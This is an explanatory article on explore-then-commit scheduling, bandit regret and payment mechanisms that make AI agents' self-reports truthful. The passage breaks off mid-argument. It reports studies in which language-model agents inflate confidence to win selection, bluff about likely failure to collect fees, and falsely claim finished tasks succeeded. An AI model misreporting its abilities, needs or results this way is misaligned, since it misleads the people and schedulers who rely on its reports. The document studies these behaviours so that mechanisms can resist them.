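# Explore-then-commit scheduling and truthful self-reports by AI agents

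## What is explore-then-commit, and what makes a report truthful?

Explore-then-commit is a rule for choosing repeatedly among options whose quality is unknown at the start. In the trial phase, the chooser tries every option on a fixed plan and estimates how well each one does. In the commit phase, it stops updating those estimates and bases its allocations on them for all the remaining rounds. For example, a company might show visitors two versions of a web page for a week, then keep the better one for the rest of the month.

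The same rule can decide which AI agent gets to work. An AI agent here is a language model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Several agents often share one limited resource. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes starting eleven coding agents at once on a single account with a model provider. Three crashed, each after using about 45,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which providers meter and bill), although the provider could have served all eleven in turn. In response, the researchers built a scheduler, a program that decides which agent gets compute, a tool or a task in each round. It helps a scheduler to have estimates of each agent's chance of success, its costs and the budget it needs, and the easiest way to get them is to ask the agent. The agent's answer is called a report. If the report also determines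 who gets resources later, the agent may do better by distorting it.

### Bandits, regret and the example

The underlying problem is the multi-armed bandit, named for a gambler choosing among slot machines that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes a basic version in which an algorithm has K options ("arms") and T rounds. Each round, it picks one arm and observes only that arm's reward, which is drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution. The algorithm explores when it picks an arm to learn about it, and exploits when it picks the arm that looks best so far. Because the number of rounds is fixed, exploring more leaves fewer rounds for exploiting.

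Regret measures how well an algorithm handles this. It is the total value lost compared with always choosing the best arm, which equals T times the best arm's average reward minus the sum of the average rewards of the arms the algorithm chose.

Suppose, for example, that a scheduler assigns one tool slot per round for 1,000 rounds, and three agents want the slot. A success is worth 1 unit. Each agent gives up some value when it uses the slot, and only that agent knows how much.

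| Agent | Success rate | Private cost | Surplus per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The scheduler is meant to maximize surplus, which is the success rate minus the cost. It gives each agent 30 trials, which uses 90 rounds and leaves 910 for the commit phase. If all three report their costs honestly, the scheduler picks B, even though A succeeds more often. Each of the 30 rounds with A yields 0.10 less surplus than a round with B, and each of the 30 rounds with C yields 0.20 less, so the trials reduce the total surplus by 3 + 6 = 9 units out of a possible 500.

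This arithmetic treats the trial averages as exact so that luck doesn't complicate the discussion of incentives. Real averages over 30 trials are noisy. With these success rates, A would come out ahead of B by chance in roughly one run out of five, and the scheduler would then commit to A.

Longer trials reduce that risk but waste more rounds. In Slivkins's analysis, each estimate is very likely within √(2 ln T / N) of the truth after N trials per arm, so total regret is at most about N × K from the trials, plus T × √(ln T / N) from committing to an arm that only looked best. The two terms balance when N is near (T/K)^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, and regret then grows like T^(2/3). *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) studies a setting very close to the example, and its default formula would give the example 145 trial rounds instead of 90.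 A better-tuned length would depend on how far apart the arms are. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) describes this as the rule's main drawback, because anyone who knew those gaps would already have almost solved the problem.

The standard adaptive alternative is UCB ("upper confidence bound"). It gives each arm an optimistic score, which is its average so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times it has tried that arm. Each round, it picks the arm with the highest score, observes the result and updates that arm's score. An arm can score high because it has done well or because UCB has barely tried it, and both are decent reasons to pick it. In the example, the bonus is still 0.68 after 30 tries and 0.21 after 300, while A and B differ by only 0.10 in surplus, so UCB would keep sampling all three agents long after round 90.

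Over long horizons, UCB has lower regret than explore-then-commit. Chen and colleagues prove that UCB's regret grows like √T when reports are honest, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million rounds would mean regret of about 1,000 for UCB and 10,000 for explore-then-commit. In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) show that the two-phase design itself causes a disadvantage. For two arms with normally distributed rewards, even the best explore-then-commit rule ends up with twice the regret of the best fully sequential one, because it cannot switch if the arm it committed to starts to do badly. This is true even though their version uses the data to decide when to stop exploring, which gives it lower regret than a fixed plan.

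The case for explore-then-commit rests on how it handles agents' reports, since learning speed alone gives no reason to prefer it. When UCB allocates rounds among agents with private costs, it subtracts each agent's reported cost from that agent's score. A report therefore affects who gets the next round, and so what the scheduler learns and who gets later rounds. Under explore-then-commit's fixed trial plan, the data don't depend on the reports, because nothing an agent says affects which agents the scheduler tries or how often.

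### What "truthful" means

Suppose A states a cost of 0.15 when its real cost is 0.30. Its apparent surplus rises to 0.55, so the scheduler picks A for all 910 commit rounds, and 91 units of surplus are lost. Whether A gains depends on how the scheduler pays agents. If it pays a flat 0.50 per round, A earns 0.20 in each commit round, when it would have earned nothing by being honest. If it pays agents the cost they state, A loses 0.15 per round, but B now has a reason to overstate its cost. If A is honest, B can state a cost of 0.19, still win, and keep the difference between that and its real cost.

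A mechanism consists of an allocation rule and a payment rule. For an agent with true cost c, let u(r) be its total earnings over all T rounds if it reports r, with the other agents' reports held fixed. The mechanism is truthful if u(c) ≥ u(r) for every r, whatever the others report. It is approximately truthful if u(c) ≥ u(r) − ε, so that lying gains the agent at most a small stated amount ε. Chen and colleagues use this definition with u averaged over randomness. Their ε covers the whole run, so lying gains at most ε/T per round on average.

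Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, set a stricter standard for truthfulness. They study an advertising auction in which advertisers know what a click is worth to them and the auctioneer learns how often users click. They require honesty to be optimal for every possible sequence of clicks, so that no advertiser ever regrets reporting honestly. Honesty is then optimal whatever an agent believes about the odds and whatever its attitude to risk.

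*No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) distinguishes "truthful", where honesty is one of the best strategies, from "strictly truthful", where it is the only best one. The difference matters because an agent that is indifferent between honesty and a lie has no reason to choose honesty. Truthfulness is also easier to guarantee for a myopic agent, which cares only about the current or next round, than for an agent that will accept a loss today to win the slot for the next 900 rounds.

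Truthfulness in this sense is a property of the mechanism, not of the agent's character. An agent can still lie under a truthful mechanism, but it cannot gain by lying.

### Lies and honest errors

A report can be wrong without being a lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the facts. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model consistently gives when it isn't under pressure to deceive. It follows, as *Did you lie?* (2026), an evaluation of lie detectors, points out, that a model isn't lying when it says something false that it believes, and that it can be lying when it says something true that it believes is false.

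Honest errors can be large. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate the chance that finished code was correct on 100 difficult programming tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave patches from its own model an average 73 per cent chance of being correct, but 35 per cent succeeded. No later allocation depended on these estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested overestimated its chances on 1,140 short Python tasks when asked before each attempt.

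A truthful mechanism does not correct overconfidence. It removes the reason to report something other than one's belief, so an overconfident agent will honestly report a probability that is too high. Nor can a scheduler distinguish honest error from strategic misreporting by comparing reports with outcomes, because an honest 0.73 and a dishonest 0.73 look the same. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the two experimentally in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. They write q for the agent's private belief and r for the number it submits, then ask the same model about the same task and evidence under different payoffs. Any part of the report's inaccuracy that changes with the payoff is strategic, and the rest is error.

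### Four kinds of report

| Report | Example | Can the scheduler check it? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private cost, stated once | "A round costs me 0.30" | No | Never |
| Forecast of the next task | "I will succeed with probability 0.70" | Only statistically, over many tasks | Afterwards, if someone runs or audits the task |
| Need for compute | "I need 200,000 tokens" | Use, yes; need, no | After the run |
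| Result of a finished task | "The fix works" | Yes, with its own measurements or records | Once the task is over |

In Chen and colleagues' model, each producer reports a cost once, before the first round, and that figure applies for the whole run. The platform observes the quality of the delivered work but not what it cost to produce. For an AI agent, the private cost might be its operator's hardware bill or other paying work that the agent has to postpone. Some costs are not private. *Agora* (2026), an auction that assigns tasks to language-model agents, computes the cost part of each bid from monetary expense and latency, which a scheduler can look up or measure itself.

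An *Agora* bid also includes a forecast. The system asks each eligible agent how confident it is about each piece of work, adjusts the answer for calibration, and counts it directly towards winning the task. A single outcome cannot refute such a forecast, since an agent that reports 0.70 should fail three times in ten. Often there is no outcome to check. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a user deciding whether to delegate work to an AI, and the user must delegate the work to learn whether the AI would have succeeded. An agent that gets out of hard tasks by reporting low confidence is therefore never tested on them. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by having every agent produce its answer before selection, so that the scheduler can audit a random sample of answers, including those it did not use.

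Agents' stated needs are hard to verify, even when their usage is measured exactly. HIVEMIND counts tokens from the provider's own responses, warns an agent at 85 per cent of its budget and stops it at 100, so it has an exact record of what each agent used. But an agent that asked for too much can use up the surplus, so its usage doesn't prove that it needed the tokens. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) finds that ignoring such exaggeration harms the planner most when resources are moderately scarce. When they are severely scarce, even a large claim gains an agent little, and when they are plentiful, every agent gets its full demand anyway.

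Whether an agent would gain by overstating or understating depends on the scheduling rule. HIVEMIND also puts tasks with low estimated token use first within each priority level. If agents supplied those estimates, they could move up the queue by understating them. Honest errors also tend to be underestimates. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), eight models predicted their own token use on 500 coding tasks. All of them tended to guess low, and the best correlation with actual use was 0.39.

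The result of a finished task is the easiest of the four to check, provided that the scheduler observes the measured outcome directly rather than taking it from the agent. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing claims with the actual state of the database in simulated customer service. Agents claimed success in 45 per cent of failed airline tasks and 47 per cent of failed retail tasks, but only 3 per cent in telecom, where the simulated customer could also verify what had happened. Telecom is only one domain, and Advani says that more are needed to establish the cause. Language models that judged the transcripts were a poor substitute for checking the database, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a second benchmark, two agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever had happened,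 so a scheduler could learn nothing from their reports, though it would be odd to call them lies.

A scheduler can check a report against records only where they cover the relevant work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish claims that the logs contradict from claims that the logs merely fail to support, which may still be true. They examined 395 claims that coding agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. For 56 of these, the records were not enough to establish what state the work had been in. Detecting omissions requires a different kind of record. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. A scheduler could catch this with a log of opened files, but would probably miss it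 if it read only the final summary.

In the most extreme case, the scheduler cannot measure rewards itself. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) models arms that receive each reward privately and choose how much of it to pass on. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (2025) uses the same arrangement. The scheduler sees only the amount disclosed, so trials run on a fixed plan record only what the agents chose to report.

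A report can affect the allocation in different ways. The scheduler may use it directly in the choice, as it does when it subtracts B's stated cost of 0.10 from B's success rate. It may ignore what agents say about their ability and rely on outcomes it measures itself, in which case those statements matter only if they change the outcomes. Or the report may be the only evidence available. Explore-then-commit guarantees only that reports don't influence who gets a trial. In the example, stated costs still affect the choice at round 91, which governs the remaining 910 rounds, and the success rates are reliable only if whoever recorded the 90 trials did so accurately. Which of the four kinds of report does separating trials from commitment protect, and what must be true of the payments, the measurements and the agents' horizons for that protection to hold?

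## Why do agents exaggerate when reports win resources?

A scheduler can give agents a reason to forecast honestly. It asks each agent for its chance of success and, after seeing the result, rewards the agent using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average reward when the forecaster states its real belief. An agent that cares only about this reward does best by being honest. If it also cares about what the scheduler does with the forecast, it may do better by misreporting.

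Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, illustrates this with a small-town mayor who asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The mayor will rent a banquet hall for a civic ceremony if the chance is above some threshold, and otherwise hold it in the park. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. If the honest forecast falls just short of the threshold, a slight exaggeration makes the forecast only slightly less accurate but leads the mayor to rent the hall. An agent that wants a tool slot is in much the same position.

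### The price of crossing a cutoff

The Brier score is a common proper scoring rule. In the version used here it pays w × [1 − (r − y)²], where r is the reported probability, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and w is the weight that turns accuracy into the same units as the agent's other payoffs. If the agent's real belief is q, the squared error it should expect is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)².

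The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the task, and the agent can't change it. The second depends on the report, so an agent that overstates its belief by d loses w × d² on average.

Suppose the scheduler gives the slot to the agent with the highest report, and winning it is worth b to the agent, apart from any reward for accuracy. If an honest report would lose but overstating by d would win, the agent gains b and loses w × d² by overstating. The agent therefore benefits from exaggerating whenever b > w × d², or d < √(b/w).

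Zhou and colleagues prove this and point out that no finite weight on accuracy removes the incentive to exaggerate. The benefit b is fixed, while the penalty for exaggerating shrinks with the square of the agent's distance from the cutoff. An agent that is 0.05 short loses only 0.0025w by closing the gap, so the scheduler would need a weight of 400b to deter it. For an agent that is 0.01 short, it would need 10,000b. The scheduler can instead take b back from the winner, which is roughly how both Boutilier and Zhou and colleagues restore honesty.

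Boutilier found the same pattern in a more general setting. The expert's payoff jumps where the decision maker would switch decisions, and the incentive to misreport is greatest there. But the decision maker is nearly indifferent between the two decisions at that point, so a small misreport does little damage. A scheduler that ranks agents by their chance of success has similar protection. If the other agents are honest, an agent that overstates its chance by d can only displace a rival whose chance is at most d higher. The resulting loss is tolerable when d is 0.03 but less so when d is 0.5.

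Agents will often not know exactly where the cutoff is. Boutilier notes that concealing the decision rule weakens the incentive to misreport but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an agent thinks the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Overstating its report by d raises its chance of winning by d, which is worth b × d, but adds w × d² to its expected penalty under the Brier score. The best overstatement is therefore b/(2w). With b at 0.1 and w at 1, that is 0.05, whereas an agent that knew the cutoff might overstate by as much as 0.32. Concealment makes the best overstatement much smaller but never zero, because when d is small enough, the gain of b × d always exceeds the penalty of w × d².

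None of this arithmetic keeps agents from misstating their costs, because the scheduler never observes the true cost and so cannot score the report against it. The payment rule alone must give agents a reason to report private costs truthfully.

### One report, many slots

So far the report has decided a single slot, but under explore-then-commit it may decide hundreds. Suppose each slot is worth 0.001 to the agent and w is 1.

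| Slots the report settles | Benefit of winning them | Largest overstatement that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The limit grows with the square root of the number of slots. The commit phase in the three-agent example lasts about 900 slots, and with that many at stake, an agent that expects to succeed one time in ten could gain by claiming it is certain to succeed. To bring the limit back down to 0.03, the scheduler would have to weight the deciding forecast 900 times as heavily.

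Scoring more forecasts doesn't help much. Even if the scheduler asked for a forecast in every round of the commit phase, the agent could lie in the one that decides the allocation and be honest in the others. If the scheduler instead reallocates every round using new reports, an agent near the cutoff can exaggerate each report slightly, but each report affects at most one slot. With commitment, more slots depend on the report that decides the allocation.

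The higher stake matters only to an agent that looks ahead. A myopic agent stops at 0.03, however long the commitment lasts.

### What models do when selection pays

The argument assumes an agent that weighs payoffs correctly, and language models may not. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models respond to the incentive without any tool for calculating it. Six agents, two each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed for two places on each of 200 web-search queries. The researchers first fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence. They then asked the same model for a final confidence under three conditions: simply asking again, rewarding only selection, and rewarding selection with an added Brier score.

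When agents were rewarded only for being selected, their confidence rose by an average of 0.218 compared with when the question was just repeated, and 95.8 per cent of those that had started below the cutoff crossed it. When the reward also included the Brier score, the rise was 0.070 and 51.6 per cent crossed. Repeating the question without either reward moved reports by an average of 0.185 from the initial confidence, so the models were fairly noisy, but no agent crossed the cutoff, so noise doesn't explain why agents crossed it when rewarded.

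The accuracy score evidently reduced exaggeration by more than the payoffs predict. The experiment set both the benefit of selection and the weight on accuracy to 1, so any overstatement smaller than 1 that wins selection raises the agent's payoff. An agent that maximized its payoff would have exaggerated enough to clear the cutoff in almost every case, despite the penalty. About half of the eligible agents didn't. They may have been reluctant to exaggerate, or they may have overestimated the penalty, and the design can't distinguish the two. Either way, a scheduler would take a risk by relying on this restraint, because it depends on the models not acting on their incentives.

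The experiment treats each agent's initial confidence as its belief. This is a reasonable proxy, but nobody can observe the belief itself. This problem affects the comparison between payoff conditions less than it affects the measured distance between a report and the initial confidence, since all three conditions start from the same frozen answers.

### When a failure can cost the next job

Agents in that experiment had no later round in which exaggerating could hurt them. Reputation might keep agents honest, and *The Confidence Game* examines to what extent it does.

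In its model, a user faces a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay a smaller fee to delegate it to an AI agent, which may fail. The agent collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. Before she decides, the agent privately learns whether its chance of success is high or low, and reports one or the other. Some agents always report honestly, and others report whatever earns them the most. The user doesn't know which kind she has or how able it is, and she revises her beliefs about both over time. The formal results cover two rounds.

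Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game, because if everyone expected honesty, some agent would gain by lying. Suppose the user is convinced that reports are honest. When an agent reports high confidence and then fails, she blames bad luck, since even a task with good odds sometimes goes wrong. An agent with a hard task can therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

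How often the agent should bluff depends on what a failure would do to its reputation:

- If its reputation would survive a failure, it should bluff on every hard task.
- If a failure would cost it the next job but a success would not, it compares the current fee with the next fee multiplied by the chance of failing. When the current fee is larger, it bluffs every time. When it is smaller, it bluffs on only some hard tasks.
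- If the user would withdraw her trust after any high report, whatever the outcome, the agent bluffs every time only when it values the current fee more than the next one.

Within the second case, more trust means more bluffing, because a more trusting user blames more failures on luck.

The model also has a strange equilibrium in which agents understate their confidence. The agent reports low confidence on every task it would probably do well and high confidence on some that it would probably fail, and the user learns to interpret the reports in reverse. This works only if she believes that honest agents are a minority, because honest agents still report high confidence on easy tasks. Agents may also have a more ordinary motive to understate, since an agent that avoids a task by reporting low confidence has no failure on record. Scheduling agents by their past success rates could unintentionally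 create this motive.

The researchers then had a language model play the agent and told it its true chance of success on each task, so it could not misjudge its chances. They varied the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee across 100 settings. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It also claimed high confidence on 98.3 per cent of the easy tasks, so it almost never understated its chances.

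In the settings where theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on about 72 per cent of them. The shortfall seems to come from misjudging the user. Where she was certain to accept a high report, the model put the chance at 0.68 on average, and where its next fee was guaranteed, it expected less than half of that fee. The model usually acted on its estimates, choosing the report they favoured in 95 per cent of the cases where they favoured one. A model that predicted the user more accurately would presumably have bluffed more.

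The incentive doesn't explain all of the exaggeration. In 36 of the 100 settings, the user would have refused to delegate anyway, so bluffing could gain nothing. The published counts imply that in at least 11 of these, the model still bluffed on half or more of its hard tasks. Some of the bluffing that looks strategic may come from a general tendency to sound confident.

Reputation can restrain an agent only while the user is still learning from its results. The user stops learning in the commit phase, so a failure in round 500 has no consequences for the agent until the next trial phase, if there is one. An agent whose forecast decides the commitment has the large stake shown in the table above and no reputation to protect for the rest of the run. Looking ahead therefore discourages bluffing when the user keeps learning, but encourages it when one report fixes the user's later choices.

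Marking down every report to allow for exaggeration recovers only part of the loss it causes. From the model's measured behaviour, *The Confidence Game* estimates that a user who took reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of what she could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent distorted its reports would still suffer 71 per cent of that loss, because she cannot separate easy tasks from hard ones by discounting reports when the agent reports high confidence on both.

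### How much is honest error?

Agents are also overconfident when they have nothing to gain from it, and a scheduler that treats this as strategic exaggeration will apply the wrong remedy. The same researchers separated the two kinds of overconfidence using multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. Asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 0.822 and answered 72.6 per cent of the questions correctly, a gap of 0.096. The gap doubled to 0.192 inside the game, so about half of the overconfidence there was present before any fee was involved.

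The added half did particular harm because it narrowed the gap in confidence between correct and wrong answers. The model's confidence was 0.285 higher on correct answers than on wrong ones outside the game, but only 0.139 higher inside it. Among reports of 0.90 or more, accuracy fell from 86.8 per cent to 74.0 per cent, although average confidence within that group barely changed.

The honest part of the exaggeration can be large by itself. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) audited a system in which agents solve a problem together and the most confident one speaks next. In the main test, three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b worked on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. Before each turn, every agent privately gave a candidate answer and a confidence score. The 23,391 usable candidate answers had an average confidence of 79.0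 per cent, but only 51.8 per cent of them were correct.

These reports did determine who got a resource, since a high score won the turn to speak. But Jiang and colleagues describe no reward for speaking, so honest error is the more likely explanation. They didn't run the same agents without routing, which would have shown whether that explanation is right.

This kind of error is fairly easy to correct on average. Jiang and colleagues fitted a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy on half of the problems and applied it to the other half, and the typical gap fell from 0.278 to 0.008. But the correction depends on agents continuing to report in the same way. If being chosen were worth something, an agent that knew about the curve could report a higher number.

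A correction also cannot supply information that the reports never contained. The audit repeated the test with Google's gemma-4-31B-it and with a set of biology questions, and found overconfidence in all four combinations of model and subject. Gemma's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones on one set of questions, and tended to be higher for wrong answers on the other. Choosing the most confident candidate gave a correct answer in 39.9 and 36.2 per cent of Gemma's turns on the two sets, while choosing at random would have given 45.5 and 47.4 per cent. A scheduler that relies on self-reports can therefore do worse than random choice even when every agent is sincere.

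Reports of need err in a different direction. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models on four kinds of work: a box-pushing puzzle, web search, software repair and warehouse management. They recorded each run without a budget limit, then replayed it to the same model up to various points and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible. Because the run was already over, the model could gain nothing from its answer.

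Underestimates were more common than overestimates in all 20 model-task pairings. Within a given task, weaker models tended to be more optimistic. On runs that eventually failed, models that had used 60 per cent of the budget still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time. They mostly recognized failure only in the last fifth. Training didn't fully correct this. After two stages of training on the puzzle, a smaller model's ranges contained the true figure only 47 per cent of the time.

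The direction of this error gives a scheduler a rough clue to an agent's motive. If the scheduler grants whatever agents ask for, strategic agents ask for too much, while honest error leads agents to ask for too little, so a pattern of inflated requests is at least suspicious. If it puts short jobs first, strategy and honest error both lead agents to underestimate. An underestimate then reveals very little about motive, and to learn more the scheduler would have to vary the payoff, as Zhou and colleagues did.

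### Misreports that gain nothing

Experiments with second-price auctions suggest that only some models report honestly when exaggeration doesn't benefit them. In such an auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so bidding its true value is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do.

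Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran three-bidder auctions in which one bidder valued the item at 90, more than the other two did. When llama-4-scout played that bidder, it bid 90 in all 30 trials. In the same role, llama-3.1-8b bid 90 in 1 of 30 trials, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

The second model's bids were probably imprecise rather than strategic. They averaged about 89 and fell on both sides of the true value. The model also won all 30 auctions at a price set by another bidder, so its misreports did not affect its payoff. This is a little worrying for anyone who monitors only results, because both models produced the right winner every time. But the test is small, and both models came from the same family and hosting company.

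Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024, updated 2026) found a similar spread in a larger set of auctions in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. They told five models to maximize expected profit. In second-price auctions, GPT-5-mini bid its true value, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid too little, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to bid too much. Neither underbidding nor overbidding could raise a bidder's profit. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid more truthfully when the researchers described the same sealed-bid auction as a rising clock, although the payoffs were unchanged. A scheduler's wording may therefore matter as well as its rules.

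GPT-5-mini was the only one of the five models that reasoned at length before bidding, and most of the others are now several generations old. If better reasoning brings agents closer to their best response, newer agents should be more truthful under rules that reward truth and exaggerate more under a hard cutoff. The choice of rule would then matter more as models improve. However, this extrapolates from one reasoning model, and the experiments didn't test it directly.

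### Do models have anything to gain?

One objection is that a language model has no interests of its own. It doesn't own the compute, and it gains nothing from the tool slot or a fee. On this view, a payoff formula describes a person or a company and has little to do with a program that predicts text.

The formula assumes only that a model's reports shift towards whatever is rewarded, not that the model wants anything. Prompts can cause this shift, for example when an operator instructs an agent to maximize profit or to finish a job whatever it takes. Several such operators may share one scheduler. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, already supports negotiation between agents that represent competing parties. In these cases, the agent acts on its operator's interest.

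Training can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. *The Confidence Game* cites evidence that tuning models on human feedback can make them manipulative, deceptive or sycophantic. If an agent can complete tasks only by winning a slot, developers who reward it for completed tasks would also be rewarding whatever reports win slots. An operator who tries several prompts and keeps the one that gets the most work would be doing the same. But training doesn't always favour self-interest. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that models trained to be agreeable may concede too early in negotiations.

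The objection does limit what the experiments establish. Zhou and colleagues told agents what selection was worth, *The Confidence Game* gave its agent a fee to earn, and Shah and colleagues told bidders to pursue profit. These studies show that models distort their reports when told the payoff, but not that an agent with an ordinary task and no stated stake would work out for itself that overclaiming wins compute. When Zhou and colleagues asked again without mentioning a reward, none of the agents below the cutoff crossed it.

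If a company runs all of its own agents and doesn't reward them for being chosen, honest error is probably a larger problem today than exaggeration, and recalibrating the reports may correct much of it. A scheduler has much less reason to trust self-reports from agents that belong to competing operators or were trained on rewards that depend on winning resources.

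## When does explore-then-commit make truth the best report?

Explore-then-commit can make truth an agent's best report when the agent is reporting a private cost and the scheduler pays agents in a particular way. Chen and colleagues prove this for a platform that repeatedly buys from competing producers. This is the clearest positive result available, but its conditions are strict, and removing almost any one of them lets some agent profit by lying.

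### The mechanism

In their model, several producers compete for one job per round, and the platform can recognize each job's type. Each producer has one fixed private cost per job, between 0 and 1, and states a cost at the start. It also has an average result for each type of job, again between 0 and 1, which the platform has to learn from its own measurements. The platform may leave a job undone, which is worth zero. A producer cares only about its payments minus its costs.

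A scheduler of AI agents would run the mechanism like this:

1. Ask each agent to state its cost.
2. For a fixed number of trial rounds, assign the slot in a way that ignores the stated costs, for instance at random. Pay whoever gets it 1, the highest possible cost, and record the result.
3. When the trials end, average each agent's results for each type of job. Never update these averages again.
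4. In every later round, subtract each agent's stated cost from its average for the current type of job. Give the slot to the agent with the highest score, or to nobody if no score is above zero. Settle ties by a rule fixed in advance.
5. Pay the winner its critical payment, which is the highest cost it could have stated and still won.

Write m for an agent's frozen average and r for its stated cost. The critical payment to agent i is then

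mᵢ − max(0, highest mⱼ − rⱼ among the other agents),

capped at 1. The agent's own stated cost does not appear in this formula. It affects whether the agent wins but not what the agent receives, just as a bid does in a second-price auction.

Chen and colleagues state in Theorem 2 that under these rules an honest cost report is at least as good for each agent as any other report, whatever the other agents report. Honest agents also never lose money in a round, because the trial payment covers every possible cost and the critical payment is never below the winner's reported cost.

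### Why lying gains nothing

The proof starts by fixing the other agents' reports and the results of the trials. Our agent's report cannot change which trials it gets, what it earns from them or any of the averages, so it can affect only what the agent earns in the commit phase.

In a commit round, an agent with true cost c faces a threshold θ, given by the formula above before the cap is applied. It wins and receives θ if it states a cost below θ, and it loses if it states a cost above θ.

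- If c is below θ, winning earns the agent θ − c, and an honest report wins.
- If c is above θ, winning would lose it money, and an honest report loses the slot and earns zero.
- If c equals θ, the agent earns zero either way.

Truth is still the best report with the cap. If θ is above 1, the agent wins with any permitted report and is paid 1, which covers any cost. If θ is below 0, no permitted report wins.

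Honest reporting is therefore optimal in each commit round taken alone. It is also optimal over the whole run, because no report affects the averages used in later rounds. This argument holds for every possible set of trial results, so it meets the stricter standard of Babaioff and colleagues.

Truth is still the best report for every agent when the trial results are misleading. Suppose that A succeeds in 24 of its 30 trials and B in only 15. The scheduler then commits to A, which is the wrong choice and reduces the surplus. But B could win only by stating a cost below zero, which the rules don't allow, so it still can't profit by lying.

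### The three agents again

With exact averages, the three agents in the running example face these thresholds:

| Agent | Frozen average | True cost | Critical payment | Earnings per slot if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

If everyone is honest, B wins. The best rival score is A's 0.40, so B receives 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 per slot, for a profit of 0.10. Over the 910 commit rounds, B earns 91 units. A can win only by stating a cost below 0.20. It would then receive 0.20 per slot for work that costs it 0.30, and lose 91 units over the same rounds.

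B has no reason to overstate its cost either. Any figure below 0.20 gets it the same slots at the same price, and any figure above 0.20 gets it nothing. The mechanism is truthful but not strictly truthful, because B does just as well by reporting 0.00 or 0.19 as by reporting its true cost.

The trials are expensive for the scheduler, which pays out 90 units and gets about 54 successes in return. It could pay a smaller fixed amount without creating a reason to lie, but an agent with a cost above that amount would lose money on its trials and might refuse to take part. Chen and colleagues' measure of regret does not count these payments, because they move money between the parties without changing the total surplus.

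The theorem also covers only one agent lying at a time. If A states a cost of 0.40 or more, it still wins nothing, but the best rival score falls to C's 0.30, which raises B's payment to 0.30 and earns B another 91 units. A single operator that owned both A and B could exploit this without the side deal that two independent operators would need.

### What goes wrong without each condition

If the scheduler cannot pay agents and each agent values the slot at more than it costs to use, stating a low cost has no downside. If A states zero, its score rises to 0.70 and it beats an honest B, which reduces surplus by 91 units, as before. If B also states zero, A still wins because it succeeds more often.

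The trials in this case did not depend on the reports, and the averages were exact. Separating trials from commitment protected the data but did not make agents state their costs honestly. Other payment rules fail too, as the flat fee and the payment of stated costs did earlier in the example. The payments don't have to be cash, but they must be in something the agent values, such as credits for future compute. An agent that pursues slots and ignores its balance will in effect behave as if there were no payments.

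**A commit rule that rewards lower costs.** Critical payments work only if stating a lower cost never reduces the number of slots an agent wins. Economists call such a rule monotone. No payment scheme can do without this property. To see why, let x(r) be the slots an agent wins by stating r and p(r) its total payment. Take two possible true costs, c and a higher cost c′. Honesty is optimal at both only if

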